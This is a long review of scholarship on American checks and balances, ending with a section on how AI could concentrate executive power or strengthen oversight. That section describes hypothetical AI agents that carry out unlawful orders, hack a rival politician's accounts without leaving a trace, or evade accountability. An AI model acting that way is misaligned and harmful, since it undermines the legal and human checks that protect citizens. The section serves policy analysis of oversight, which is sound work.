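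Bulman-Pozen does not claim that party explains every act of state resistance, and she postpones the question of whether the arrangement is good. James Gardner (2014), a law professor who replied to her, accepts her description but fears that partisan federalism will undermine the protection of liberty, which he considers the main purpose of dividing power between states and nation. He had argued earlier that the national parties have colonized state politics and left states without an agenda of their own. Bulman-Pozen answers that the parties have two rival national agendas, so a state that adopts one of them still dissents from a government pursuing the other. Her answer applies only where the parties disagree, so it does not address people whom both parties neglect.

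### Where branch rivalry survives

*Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Gregory Elinson, 2023) is the most direct challenge to Levinson and Pildes. Elinson argues that conflict within parties matters as much to the separation of powers as conflict between them, and in an earlier draft he called unified and divided government "fundamentally incomplete heuristics". He draws on the Clinton and Trump impeachments and on efforts to reform immigration, health care and Social Security law. In 2017, for example, the Republican attempt to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act had the support of a president whose party held both chambers, but it failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49 because three Republicans voted no.

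Elinson also denies that divided government works as the party theory predicts. He writes that setting a majority of one party against a president of the other "has yet to yield a sustained defense of legislative prerogatives". An opposition party wants to defeat the current president but expects to hold the presidency itself before long, so it has little reason to permanently weaken the office.

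The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) agrees that parties now check each other but objects to this on principle, treating it as a breakdown. It argues that members of Congress should still defend the institution's power, and that those who do so only when the other party holds the White House are failing at their job. This gives a standard for judging officials but doesn't explain what would motivate them to meet it.

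Jacob Levy takes a middle position in the lecture published as *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022). He describes party competition and separated powers as coexisting uneasily, under a strain he considers very serious, which implies that the older rivalry has not disappeared. The law professor Josh Chafetz puts more emphasis on structure. In a 2011 review essay, he wrote that the virtue of separated powers is that they make conflict possible by giving different interests places within government. On that view, the party theory explains who starts a fight, and the separate offices explain why the losing side still has a position in government from which to oppose the winners. His book *Congress's Constitution* (2017) traces the tools each chamber has developed over centuries, such as punishment for contempt and control of its own rules.

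Habits of this kind can survive unified government. By custom, the Senate Judiciary Committee advances a nominee for a federal trial court only if both senators from the nominee's state consent. In 2025 Trump pressed the committee's Republican chairman, Chuck Grassley, to abandon the custom, and Grassley refused. The custom gives every senator a say over trial judges in their own state, so keeping it served the ambitions of senators in both parties, much as Madison would have predicted. Defending Congress's power to declare war brings no senator a comparable reward.

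The political scientist Theodore Lowi wrote *President v. Congress* (1997) nine years before Levinson and Pildes, who cite him, though he is sometimes listed among their critics. In his subtitle he asked what the "two-party duopoly" had done to the separation of powers, so his complaint was that there are only two parties, which matters a great deal if the two ever agree.

### If the two parties made peace

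If party rivalry supplies the motive behind most checks, a lasting deal between the leaders of the two parties would disable those checks while leaving every formal power in place. Committees could still issue subpoenas, senators could still reject nominees, and state attorneys general could still sue, but few of them would want to. The opposing party has every reason to expose a bargain between a president and his allies in the Senate, but it would be part of a deal between party leaders. The more disciplined the parties are, the fewer members would break ranks over such a deal.

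A deal between parties is harmful when each side stops exposing the other's abuses for as long as the other does the same. Such a deal may not need written terms, because either side can punish a breach by revealing what it knows. Ordinary compromise does not have this effect. Parties that agree on a budget still attack each other, and divided government could not function without such agreements.

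Something similar happened in California in 2001, when Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. They agreed with Republicans on new district maps that protected both parties' incumbents, and in the 2004 elections none of the 153 congressional and legislative seats at stake changed party. The voters were the excluded public, harmed by a bargain among officials in which they had no part. They could still vote, and courts could still hear challenges. In 2008 they used a ballot initiative to give the drawing of state legislative districts to a citizens' commission. This remedy did not depend on either party's leaders, and federal law does not offer it.

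Governors and presidents of opposing parties can also strike bargains, and party rivalry does not prevent this when each side has something the other wants. A federal agency may grant a waiver that excuses a state from conditions Congress wrote into a program. The governor gains flexibility and the president gains the state's participation, while Congress and the people the conditions protected have no part in the bargain. Bulman-Pozen notes that the growing use of such waivers raises questions about collusion between states and the federal executive.

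A national pact between the parties would be much harder to keep than a deal over district maps. Bulman-Pozen describes modern parties as networks of candidates, donors, activists and interest groups that no central committee controls. A state attorney general can build a career by suing the administration, whatever her party's leaders in Washington have promised, and a primary challenger can campaign against the pact. The party factions that Elinson describes would thus help protect the public from the parties' own leaders. Lowi's duopoly makes a pact easier to keep, because voters who object to it have no large third party to turn to.

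Pildes later came to see some of this disorder as a problem. In *The Decline of American Government* he argued that commentators dwell too much on polarization and too little on the fragmentation of political power, which has left party leaders unable to hold their members to an agreement. He wanted stronger leaders so that government could act, but leaders who can get their members to vote for a budget are also better able to keep them quiet about an abuse.

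## The case that formal checks do little, or protect the wrong people

Madison relied on officials' attachment to their office, while Levinson and Pildes relied on officials' attachment to a party. Both accounts assume that constitutional powers matter once someone has a reason to use them. Some scholars disagree and think presidents would behave much the same without formal checks, because something outside government restrains them. Others think the checks have real effects but can end up serving a rich minority.

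### Dahl's society of many groups

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition* (2013; first edition 1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl rewrote Madison's argument as definitions and hypotheses that he could examine one at a time. The starting hypothesis is that any person or group will tyrannize over others unless external checks prevent it. Dahl defines an external check as rewards and penalties, or the expectation of them, from anyone other than the person they restrain. Tyranny means a severe deprivation of a natural right. Under this definition of a check, newspapers, churches and trade unions can supply checks, just as senators can.

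Madison's argument therefore also needs the premise that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands removes the external checks. In *The Federalist 47* he called such an accumulation the definition of tyranny. Dahl pointed out that if this is only a definition, it is trivially true that a free republic must avoid it, but if it is a claim about the world, it needs evidence. Britain is an awkward case for that claim, because a cabinet with a disciplined majority controls both lawmaking and administration there, yet elections, newspapers and associations still restrain it.

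Dahl concluded that Madison had exaggerated the checks officials place on one another and underestimated those that arise in any society with many independent groups. He doubted that constitutional checks would prevent tyranny without these social ones, or that the United States needed all of its constitutional checks when the social ones were present. In Richard Krouse's account of the theory, *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), elections and constant political competition force leaders to consider a large and varied set of minorities. This distinguishes the system from dictatorship, which is government by one minority rather than by "minorities". The system also depends on agreement about the rules of the game, which Dahl thought was strongest among the politically active.

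This view is closer to Madison's than it first appears. In No. 10, Madison had already relied on the variety of interests in a large republic. A later commentary, *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, traces Dahl's moral aim, that nobody should hold unchecked power, to the Madisonian system he rejected. Dahl (2005), in *James Madison*, argues that Madison changed his mind with experience, coming to see a minority as the greatest threat and a majority party as the defense against it.

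Social checks work best for people who can organize. Dahl wrote that any "active and legitimate" group would probably make itself heard at some stage of a decision, but at the time Southern state governments were keeping most of their Black citizens from voting. Krouse reports that critics called Dahl's account an elite theory of democracy, and largely agrees with them that Dahl's early work treats the existing system as the best available. In a later essay, Dahl doubted that anyone with democratic beliefs could be satisfied with the American system merely because it was not an oligarchy.

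In *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* (2014, first published in 1978), George Carey argues against Dahl and other critics that Madison separated powers to prevent arbitrary and capricious government, not to thwart majorities. If he is right, a society with many active groups can only partly replace formal checks. A government that listens to many groups can still jail an unpopular man without a proper trial, and he needs a judge whom the government cannot dismiss. The groups often need such a judge too. The opponents of Richard Nixon's impoundments were numerous and well organized, but many of them recovered their money only by suing. Dahl's argument still counts against the stronger claim that a country needs the particular American set of checks to stay free.

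### Officials who do not want an empire

In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), Daryl Levinson questioned the motive that Madison assigned to office-holders. He argued that judges imagine governments as firms that seek power instead of profit. A firm's owners keep its profits, but a member of Congress takes home nothing when Congress grows stronger, and her own goals often lead her to give power away. For example, Congress can pass a popular law promising clean air, leave an agency to decide which factories must pay, and then complain about the agency.

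He applied the same reasoning to federalism and to property. Courts protect states on the assumption that Congress wants to absorb their functions, but its members may prefer to leave a function, and the blame for its failures, with a governor. Courts also expect the duty to compensate owners to make governments careful about seizing land. But taxpayers pay the compensation, so it deters an official only if taxpayers notice and object.

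The argument is weakest for the presidency. A president does not share the powers of his office with hundreds of colleagues, so his own ambition and the office's authority grow together. The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell argued in 1999 that presidents have strong reasons to extend their power by acting alone, while members of Congress face a collective action problem in resisting, because each bears the burden of a fight whose benefits go to all. Individual legislators do defend privileges that they use personally, as Chuck Grassley did with the custom that gives senators a say over trial judges. These points make Levinson's conclusion more worrying, because if only one branch has a leader with strong personal reasons to expand its power, rivalry between branches will tend to favor that branch.

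Magill argues that judges and commentators who say an innovation has upset the balance between the branches cannot describe the ideal balance, measure how power is currently distributed or predict how a new arrangement will change that distribution. She also rejects their assumption that each branch has a single set of interests.

Magill finds the three kinds of power just as hard to tell apart in disputed cases. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the one-chamber veto, which the House had used to override a decision to let an immigrant named Chadha stay in the country. The Court reasoned that the House had legislated because it had altered his legal rights. But a critic whom Magill quotes observed that the statute could be read as giving Chadha only a right to stay unless one chamber objected, and on that reading the veto altered nothing. Three years later the Court barred the Comptroller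 General from dictating spending cuts to the president under a deficit-reduction law. That power would have been invalid whether the justices called it executive or legislative, so the case did little to clarify the difference.

None of this worries Magill, who relies on officials' different incentives to keep power dispersed. But party loyalty can align those incentives, and dividing power among many officials gives no protection if they all want the same thing.

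Defenders of the checks also need not accept her demand for a measure of balance. *Madisonian Separation of Powers* describes Madison's design as a set of processes through which the departments can rearrange their powers as they learn from experience, with no fixed allocation. On this reading, nobody needs to know the right balance in advance, provided that each department can still contest the next change. Judges can ask whether a check has been disabled, which is a narrower question than whether power is balanced. A president who conceals spending decisions that a statute requires him to report has disabled a check, whatever the overall distribution of power.

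### Elections and opinion without much law

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accepted that Madison's system had largely collapsed but denied that this left the president free to do as he liked. They emphasized how legislatures behave in a crisis. Within a week of the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion financial rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed one. Both times it gave the executive broad discretion because it lacked the information and time to do otherwise.

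Laws meant to limit presidents work little better in this account. Legislators cannot foresee the next emergency, so they write vague standards and exceptions. Judges who doubt their own competence defer to the executive when the stakes are high. After the emergency, Congress seldom takes back the powers it granted.

The remaining check on a president is political. He wants re-election or a successor from his own party, and he needs public support to accomplish much. If the public suspects his motives, it will resist even policies that would help it. A well-meaning president therefore has reason to show he can be trusted, for example by appointing members of the other party, submitting to an independent inquiry or releasing information he could have kept secret. Posner and Vermeule thought the American fear of dictatorship was exaggerated, because rich and long-established democracies have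 rarely become dictatorships.

Pildes replied in a 2012 review titled *Law and the President* that Posner and Vermeule had separated law from politics too sharply. A president's reputation for obeying the law is part of his political standing. When the Supreme Court ordered Nixon in 1974 to surrender the White House tapes, he complied. Posner and Vermeule can explain this by his fear of Congress and the public, but the ruling also gave his scattered opponents, including some in his own party, a common test of whether he had gone too far. Public opinion on its own seldom supplies such a test, because a president's supporters and opponents disagree about what counts as abuse.

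Public opinion also has limits as a safeguard. It does little for people whom most voters dislike or never hear about, such as foreign detainees. It works slowly, and voters had to wait almost two years into Donald Trump's term for a chance to change control of Congress. Elections can discipline a president only if he does not control how they are run, and that depends on law and the states' powers.

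Both sides expect a president to obey a court when the public supports the ruling. Cases in which he obeys an unpopular ruling, or defies a popular one without consequences, would be better evidence for deciding between the two views.

### Why a majority might vote its checks away

Voters have sometimes chosen to weaken checks on their presidents, which is puzzling if those checks protect the public. In December 1999, 72 percent of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that created a single-chamber legislature and transferred lawmaking powers to President Hugo Chávez. In September 2008, 64 percent of voters in Ecuador approved a constitution that let President Rafael Correa suspend the legislature, and in January 2009, 61 percent in Bolivia approved one that strengthened President Evo Morales. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik 2013)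 offers an explanation in which these voters were neither foolish nor deceived.

In the model, a poor majority and a rich minority pay the same tax rate, up to some maximum. Politicians can give the revenue to the poor, give it to the rich or keep some for themselves as "rents". They care about their own money and about the income of the group they come from. Each extra dollar of their own is worth less to them than the last.

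Events then happen in a fixed order:

1. Citizens vote on whether the constitution will include checks.
2. They elect a president and a legislator. The poor are the majority and choose politicians from their own group.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize, which happens with probability *q*.
4. If the rich have organized, they can offer bribes in return for a specific policy.
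5. The politicians set taxes and spending. Nothing they said before the election binds them.

Without checks, the president decides everything. He taxes at the maximum rate, keeps an amount *R\** and gives the rest to the poor. At *R\**, he values another dollar for himself exactly as much as giving that dollar to the poor, so α*v*′(*R\**) = (1 − α)/(1 − δ), where α is the weight he puts on his own money, *v* is the value he gets from it and δ is the rich share of the population. The rich cannot gain by bribing him, because they would have to pay him at least a dollar for each dollar he took from the poor.

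With checks, the president still sets the tax and the payments to each group, but the legislator can redirect any rents. The president knows that the legislator would take them all, so he leaves none, and the poor receive all the revenue. So far the checks work as Madison wanted. But because the president now has no rents, the first dollars of a bribe are very valuable to him, and for a modest bribe he will give up a much larger sum that would have gone to the poor.

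An example that is not in the paper shows the trade-off. Suppose that total income is 100, that the poor are four-fifths of the population and earn half the income, and that the maximum tax of 40 percent raises 40. Suppose also that *R\** is 4 and that the value of money to a politician rises with its square root. Each group then ends up with the following amounts after taxes, payments and bribes:

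| | The poor | The rich | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 66 | 30 | 4 |
| Checks, rich not organized | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Checks, rich organized | 62 | 34 | 4 |

If the poor give up checks, they lose 4 for certain. If they keep checks, they lose 8 with probability *q*, so they should abolish checks when the rich are more likely than not to organize. In general, the certain loss is *R\** and the possible loss is *v*(*R\**)/*v*′(*R\**), as long as the president cares enough about the poor. If he cares mostly about money, the rich can bribe him to give them the whole tax revenue.

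The legislator does not prevent this, because his check covers rents but not payments to the poor. Acemoglu and colleagues report similar results when they model checks as several officials who can each veto policy, which suggests that the finding does not depend on this setup. They also find that voters are more likely to keep checks where inequality and the maximum tax are lower, since there is less redistribution for a bribe to stop.

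Their survey evidence comes from 18 Latin American countries in 2008, where pollsters asked people whether they would support a president who closed the legislature. In countries the researchers classed as captured by an elite, people with lower incomes and those who favored redistribution were more inclined to say yes than their counterparts in countries with stronger democracies. However, one of the criteria for capture was that a country had held referendums or passed reforms to strengthen the president, which is close to assuming the theory they were testing. They also concede that the presidents who campaigned for these constitutions attacked the "oligarchy" but never claimed that checks make a president cheaper to buy off.

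The explanation holds only if the president keeps caring about the people who elected him. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if politicians wanted only money, the poor would never vote to remove checks. Their game also ends after one round, whereas a real president without checks can change the rules for the next election. The voters of 1999 gave up more than a share of tax revenue, because in 2017 Venezuela's highest court, which Chávez and his successor had filled with loyalists, tried to take over the powers of a legislature that the opposition had won. The argument is most persuasive where wealthy, organized groups already control the officials who are supposed to check the president, and Acemoglu and colleagues limit it to countries with weak institutions.

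### What comparisons between countries show

Many democracies have checks on power but no separately elected president. In *The New Separation of Powers*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2000) calls their system "constrained parliamentarianism". A prime minister governs as long as she keeps the support of an elected chamber, while a written constitution, a bill of rights and a constitutional court limit them both. Japan, Germany and Italy adopted versions of it after the Second World War. The Germans had particular reason to avoid a strong elected presidency, since President Hindenburg had appointed Hitler as chancellor.

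Japan's system also shows how a formal power can go unused. The upper house can block a bill unless the lower house passes it again by a two-thirds majority, but this mattered little between 1955 and 1989, while one party held large majorities in both houses. Opposition parties won control of the upper house in 1989 and, under the same constitution, used it to block important legislation, including a plan to send Japanese forces to the buildup before the Gulf War.

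*The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), by the political scientist Juan Linz, makes the best-known case against electing the president and legislature separately. Both can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which is right when they clash. Fixed terms make it hard to remove a president who has lost his support, and a candidate with little more than a third of the vote can win the whole executive, as Salvador Allende did in Chile in 1970, three years before a military coup. Linz thought the United States had escaped these dangers partly because its parties were undisciplined, but they are far more disciplined now.

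Counts of surviving democracies seemed to support him. Alfred Stepan and Cindy Skach (1993) examined 53 countries that were democratic for at least one year between 1973 and 1989 and were outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Of the 28 with parliamentary systems, 61 percent stayed democratic for ten years in a row, compared with 20 percent of the 25 with presidential systems.

José Antonio Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) confirmed that presidential democracies break down sooner than parliamentary ones but disputed that presidentialism was the cause. For 1946 to 2002, he estimated the expected life of a presidential democracy at about 24 years and that of a parliamentary one at about 58. Democracies that replaced military dictatorships were more fragile under either system, and presidential systems were more common in countries that had been under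 military rule, especially in Latin America. Once he accounted for this, presidentialism had no clear effect on survival. He also found that presidents without a legislative majority often built coalitions and that deadlock did not make a breakdown more likely.

The question is not fully settled, because Milan Svolik (2008) separated democracies that had become secure from those still at risk and found that presidential systems were less likely to become secure, even after he accounted for a military past. Either way, these studies test only one feature, the separate election of the chief executive. They show that a country can remain free without it, which supports Dahl, but a parliamentary democracy with a strong constitutional court still has many formal checks.

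The evidence on courts is more favorable to formal rules. In *Judicial Checks and Balances* (2004), Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Andrei Shleifer coded the constitutions and laws of 71 countries. They measured judicial independence by how long senior judges hold office and whether their decisions count as a source of law. They measured constitutional review by whether judges can test statutes against the constitution and how hard the constitution is to amend. Countries with more independent judges tended to have greater economic freedom, such as secure property rights. Constitutional review was associated mainly with political freedom, such as democratic rights.

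This comparison covers countries at roughly one time, so it cannot establish that the rules came first. Free countries may be more willing to protect judges, and some third factor, such as a legal tradition inherited from Britain, may encourage both freedom and protection for judges. Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt (2003) measured the written rules and the actual treatment of judges separately in 57 countries. Economic growth was higher where judges were independent in practice, but independence on paper made no difference. They studied growth rather than freedom, but the gap between written rules and practice matters for both.

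James Melton and Tom Ginsburg (2014) then asked which written protections for judges make them more independent in practice. Of the protections they examined, only the rules on how judges are chosen and removed had an effect, and only when both were in place. The effect was strongest in authoritarian countries and where other checks were weak, which is where Dahl's social checks can do the least.

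## The case that AI weakens the checks, and the case that it can restore them

The debate over formal checks mostly concerns rivals outside the executive branch, such as legislators, judges, voters and organized groups, but a president also meets resistance from the people who carry out his orders. He governs through nearly three million civilian employees, any of whom can delay, misread, refuse or leak an instruction. Harry Truman predicted that nothing would happen when Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, gave orders from the Oval Office. Some legal scholars now expect artificial intelligence to remove much of this resistance, which would strengthen the president against every rival. Several of them have also suggested ways AI could help those rivals.

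### The president's preferences at every desk

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. The title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that because the Constitution vests executive power in one president, the president must be able to control everyone who exercises it. Supporters of the theory have fought mainly for the president's power to fire officials. Rozenshtein thinks the harder obstacle to presidential control has been practical, because even a president who could fire anyone would not know what some 400 agencies were deciding.

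He expects AI to remove that obstacle by serving as the president's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agency staff would have to submit memos and draft decisions to the model, which would compare them with the president's likely view. Aides would regularly show him a sample of the results and use his reactions to correct the model. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues himself, but this system would give him a working opinion on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

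The Trump administration tried something cruder in 2025. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, a unit set up to cut staff and spending, used an open model from Meta to sort employees' replies to a mass email offering them the option to resign. He later said he did not know how far the effort had got and called the unit a "shambles".

The Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks AI would help the president more by bringing information up from the agencies than by carrying the president's preferences down to them. He imagines a single system in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents for defense, diplomacy, the Treasury and other areas, each with access to classified and unclassified data. Congress would then face a president who could find out about any program by asking the system. Most current rules on government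 AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

Rozenshtein's other four trends enlarge what a president could do with such control:

| Trend | What has limited presidents | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks make the threat constant, and the president's own systems may judge how serious it is |
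| Law enforcement | Agencies lack the staff to pursue every violation | Automated surveillance finds them all, so penalties that Congress meant for serious cases fall on minor ones |
| Public messaging | Each message takes people and time | The government sends every voter a different message at almost no cost |
| National security | Congress and the courts can ask officials to explain a decision | Secrecy conceals systems that even their operators cannot explain, and an operation may end before anyone outside hears of it |

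These trends are not equally convincing. Even if a system identified everyone who has overstayed a visa, arresting them, hearing their cases and deporting them would still take officers, judges and money from Congress. The messaging argument rests on the doctrine that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. But in Rozenshtein's example, the White House also gets platforms to bury news of congressional hearings, and the Supreme Court has held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The president's opponents can also produce messages cheaply. More than 40 emergencies are already in force, so presidents have not needed AI to prolong them.

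In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could represent a president reliably. In September 2025, US forces struck a suspected drug boat twice in the campaign against Venezuelan smuggling, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith asked whether a model trained on Trump's words would have served him better than the officials who planned the operation. Rozenshtein replied that Trump's preferences are unstable, and that a model would help least in prominent cases, where close aides already try to work out what the president wants. He said it would matter most in routine decisions those aides never see.

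Goldsmith also noted that officials who deliberate over a decision may raise facts the president did not know. A model that only predicts his opinion would leave them out, so a well-informed president might prefer models trained on his expert cabinet secretaries. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought that this too would strengthen presidential control. Goldsmith was "very skeptical" that the government could build any of these systems within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that total control was unlikely that soon, but said an agency could already run every asylum application through a scoring model and raise or lower the approval rate to suit the president.

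By the end Rozenshtein was defending a smaller claim, that even "a 10 percent more powerful executive" would matter a great deal because Congress is already so weak. This claim requires only that AI, even if imperfect, follow the president's wishes somewhat better than civil servants do, in enough offices to add up to that increase.

Goldsmith asked why this would be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Quicker obedience to lawful orders may benefit the voters who chose the president. The danger to the checks comes mainly from unlawful orders and from lawful powers that a president uses to punish opponents.

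### What people in the executive branch contribute

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four protections that the country could lose if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did the work of civil servants and soldiers. Each loss would damage at least one of the four conditions for a working check.

If AI agents replaced human subordinates, no employee would be left to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, a later administration can prosecute those who obey, and many have moral limits of their own. An AI agent has none of these reasons to refuse unless its designers build in a substitute. Without one, the second condition, a motive to act, would be missing from the positions that are often best placed to stop an abuse early. An agency could also replace an AI agent that objected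 without having to find a new employee.

Fewer leaks would make the first condition, that someone learns of the abuse, harder to meet. Because insiders spoke up, the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the torture at Abu Ghraib prison and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the earlier example, a plan that needed 33 people stayed secret about 18 percent of the time. If AI agents do the work of 30 of them and never leak, the remaining three people keep the secret about 86 percent of the time.

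However, a presidential model would store the president's questions and its own answers, whereas a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could forbid spending on the system unless it preserved these logs. They would help only if somebody outside the White House could read them, and a president would probably claim executive privilege, the right to keep his deliberations confidential.

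AI agents could also act too quickly for the courts, which would weaken the third condition, legal means. A judge can stop a policy before it does harm only if someone has time to sue. Nixon held money back for months, so the states that sued could still recover it. If an AI system canceled thousands of grants overnight, courts could order the government to restore them, but if it released private medical records, courts could not undo the release. The people whose records were released would have to sue for damages, which are hard to win from the federal government.

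Finally, it may be unclear who acted. If an AI agent hacked a rival politician's accounts without revealing that it worked for the government, investigators might know of the crime but have no suspect, and the victim would have nobody to sue. This damages both the first and third conditions.

None of the four losses concerns the last condition, that nobody buys a rival off. An AI agent has no career to protect and no use for a bribe, but the officials who instruct it have careers and can be bribed. AI might also help rival officials negotiate a deal.

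O'Keefe and colleagues describe what they expect if no law requires otherwise, and they acknowledge that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. Their evidence that the checks are already under strain is about people, including the mass firing of inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the declining independence of the Justice Department. They also list government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against misuse, which suggest that suppliers now do some of the refusing that civil servants used to do. But a supplier can refuse only while it controls the model. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the government from using a model it had already released for anyone to run.

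### When the government needs fewer people

In the long run, AI could weaken citizens as well as civil servants. Governments depend on the public for taxes, soldiers and skilled workers. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and even dictators need police officers who will obey. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them. If AI systems produced most of a country's income and staffed its security forces, its government might be able to ignore its citizens too.

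Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed this danger with the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. She described labor as something valuable that nobody can seize from people. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or invade a country needs many others to cooperate, which limits how extreme the plan can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would not give it up. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep it, but she imagined parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI tools and candidates competing over government payments to people without jobs, while a small group settled foreign policy and investment.

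If this argument is right, AI would weaken the checks that Robert Dahl trusted most. A trade union can restrain a government if its strikes are disruptive, but a strike by workers whom nobody needs disrupts very little. Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states, because it became rich from oil after its democratic institutions were secure and has kept them. The argument also depends on AI doing most paid work. Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving at its present level, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of the kind that has occurred before.

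### Equipping the other branches

O'Keefe and colleagues think that keeping the constitutional balance may require AI in Congress and the courts to improve faster than it otherwise would. They pose their ideas as research questions, and the boldest would build checks into the executive's own systems. An agency's AI might send designated committees continuous updates, alert Congress when it detected an abuse, and hand over documents that a committee subpoenaed. Another AI system might audit a secret program and report on its conduct without revealing its secrets. Agency systems might also obey court orders automatically, and employees might get an untraceable way to send evidence to inspectors general.

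Under the subpoena proposal, committees would not have to rely on the president's own Justice Department to punish defiance. But the system would deliver the documents before a court could decide whether the president had a valid claim of privilege. Automatic obedience to judges has a similar problem, because a mistaken order would take effect before an appeals court could suspend it. Designers could add a short delay for appeals, but it would have to end before the agency could do harm.

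These designs also need a law or the president's consent. Rozenshtein proposes several statutes, including one that would require Congress to approve powerful AI systems before agencies use them and another that would end emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. A president can veto such limits on his power, and the Democrats in the next Congress will lack the votes to override him. Their best chance may be to attach conditions to spending bills he wants to sign. Even then, an agency could read the conditions narrowly or classify the AI system as secret.

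Other ideas would give the overseers their own tools and expertise, which takes less cooperation from the president. Rozenshtein wants technical training for judges, independent experts for courts to consult, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until it lost its funding in 1995. Hadshar favors giving several branches of government the best AI systems, because the existing checks developed over centuries to work at human speed. She also warns that some safeguards help both sides. A tool that helps citizens organize could also help people plan a coup. An audit that finds hidden instructions in a company's model could block a takeover by the company, but it could also remove a secret shutdown the company had included in case a government misused the model.

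Her call for equal access raises practical questions that the economist Tyler Cowen asked in *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He supposed that an AI system could judge policies better than human analysts and plan the most effective election campaigns. If everyone could use it, there would be few political problems. If it were expensive or restricted for security reasons, someone would have to decide whether every member of the House could consult it and whether incumbents could use it against challengers. The president might claim it as a kind of weapon and veto other people's access, and a party that won the presidency and both chambers might monopolize it. Cowen also asked what a governor with an urgent question would do, and whether Texas would build its own model.

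His questions about parties matter as much as his questions about branches. If each chamber's majority controlled access to AI systems, a president's allies in Congress could keep the best one from the members with the strongest motive to use it against him. Guaranteeing the minority equal access would prevent this, and such a rule would be easier to write than one granting the minority subpoena power, because using a model doesn't compel anyone to testify.

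### What oversight bodies have achieved with AI

The clearest published test comes from the Congressional Research Service, which gives members of Congress confidential, nonpartisan analysis. It spent two years testing six language models on bill summaries, and fewer than 3 percent of the 3,000 summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to the website Legis1. The service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" to produce analysis for members, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. She now plans to use AI for single steps of the work, such as finding bills about to reach a vote.

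This result is less informative about the newest models, because the total covers two years of rapid change and combines six models that may have differed widely. A summary that falls short of the service's standard for publication may still help an aide find an important clause. Donfried also had a reason to stress the value of her staff. FedScoop reports that during the hearing one representative asked an AI system whether it should replace them. The service plans to run a fairer test in fiscal 2027, comparing five commercial products over 12 months.

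Congress's audit agency, GAO, uses AI for narrower tasks. By March 2026 it was using AI to search audits of organizations that spend federal money, group public comments on proposed rules by theme, extract information from long documents and find new laws that require GAO to conduct an audit. A general AI assistant for staff was still a prototype. The agency's chief data officer says these tools help it keep up with the growing number of audits that Congress requests, according to Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool*. This claim concerns workload and doesn't establish whether the tools have exposed any abuse that auditors would have missed.

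GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) rates the agency as "foundational" or "developing" in all five areas it assesses, below the top rating of "advanced". GAO plans to create measures of results before it updates the strategy in 2027. Its staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, tie it to verifiable sources, and disclose it. The strategy also rules out AI as a substitute for site visits and other first-hand evidence, which matters because an agency that wanted to mislead its auditors could tamper with the files an AI system reads.

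Members of Congress and their aides have adopted AI faster and with fewer rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, and both chambers allow several commercial products for official work, with little oversight. Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded", left over from the chatbot that helped write it. She said that most staff use AI. Congress can get the tools, but drafting questions faster does not compel witnesses to answer them.

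### Access, speed and will

The two views differ partly over whether access means having the models or also having the data. Commercial chatbots have spread widely through Congress. By the end of 2025 about 150 member offices had licenses for Microsoft's Copilot, a speaker told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, and every office was to be offered them in January. But a committee with the same model as an agency still lacks the agency's data. The system DiNapoli describes would be powerful mainly because of the records it could read, and GAO or a committee would need those same records to check it. Equally capable models would help Congress most where the evidence is already outside the executive's control, as it was when states noticed that their grants had not arrived. It is also unclear whether branches that use the same vendor would still catch each other's mistakes.

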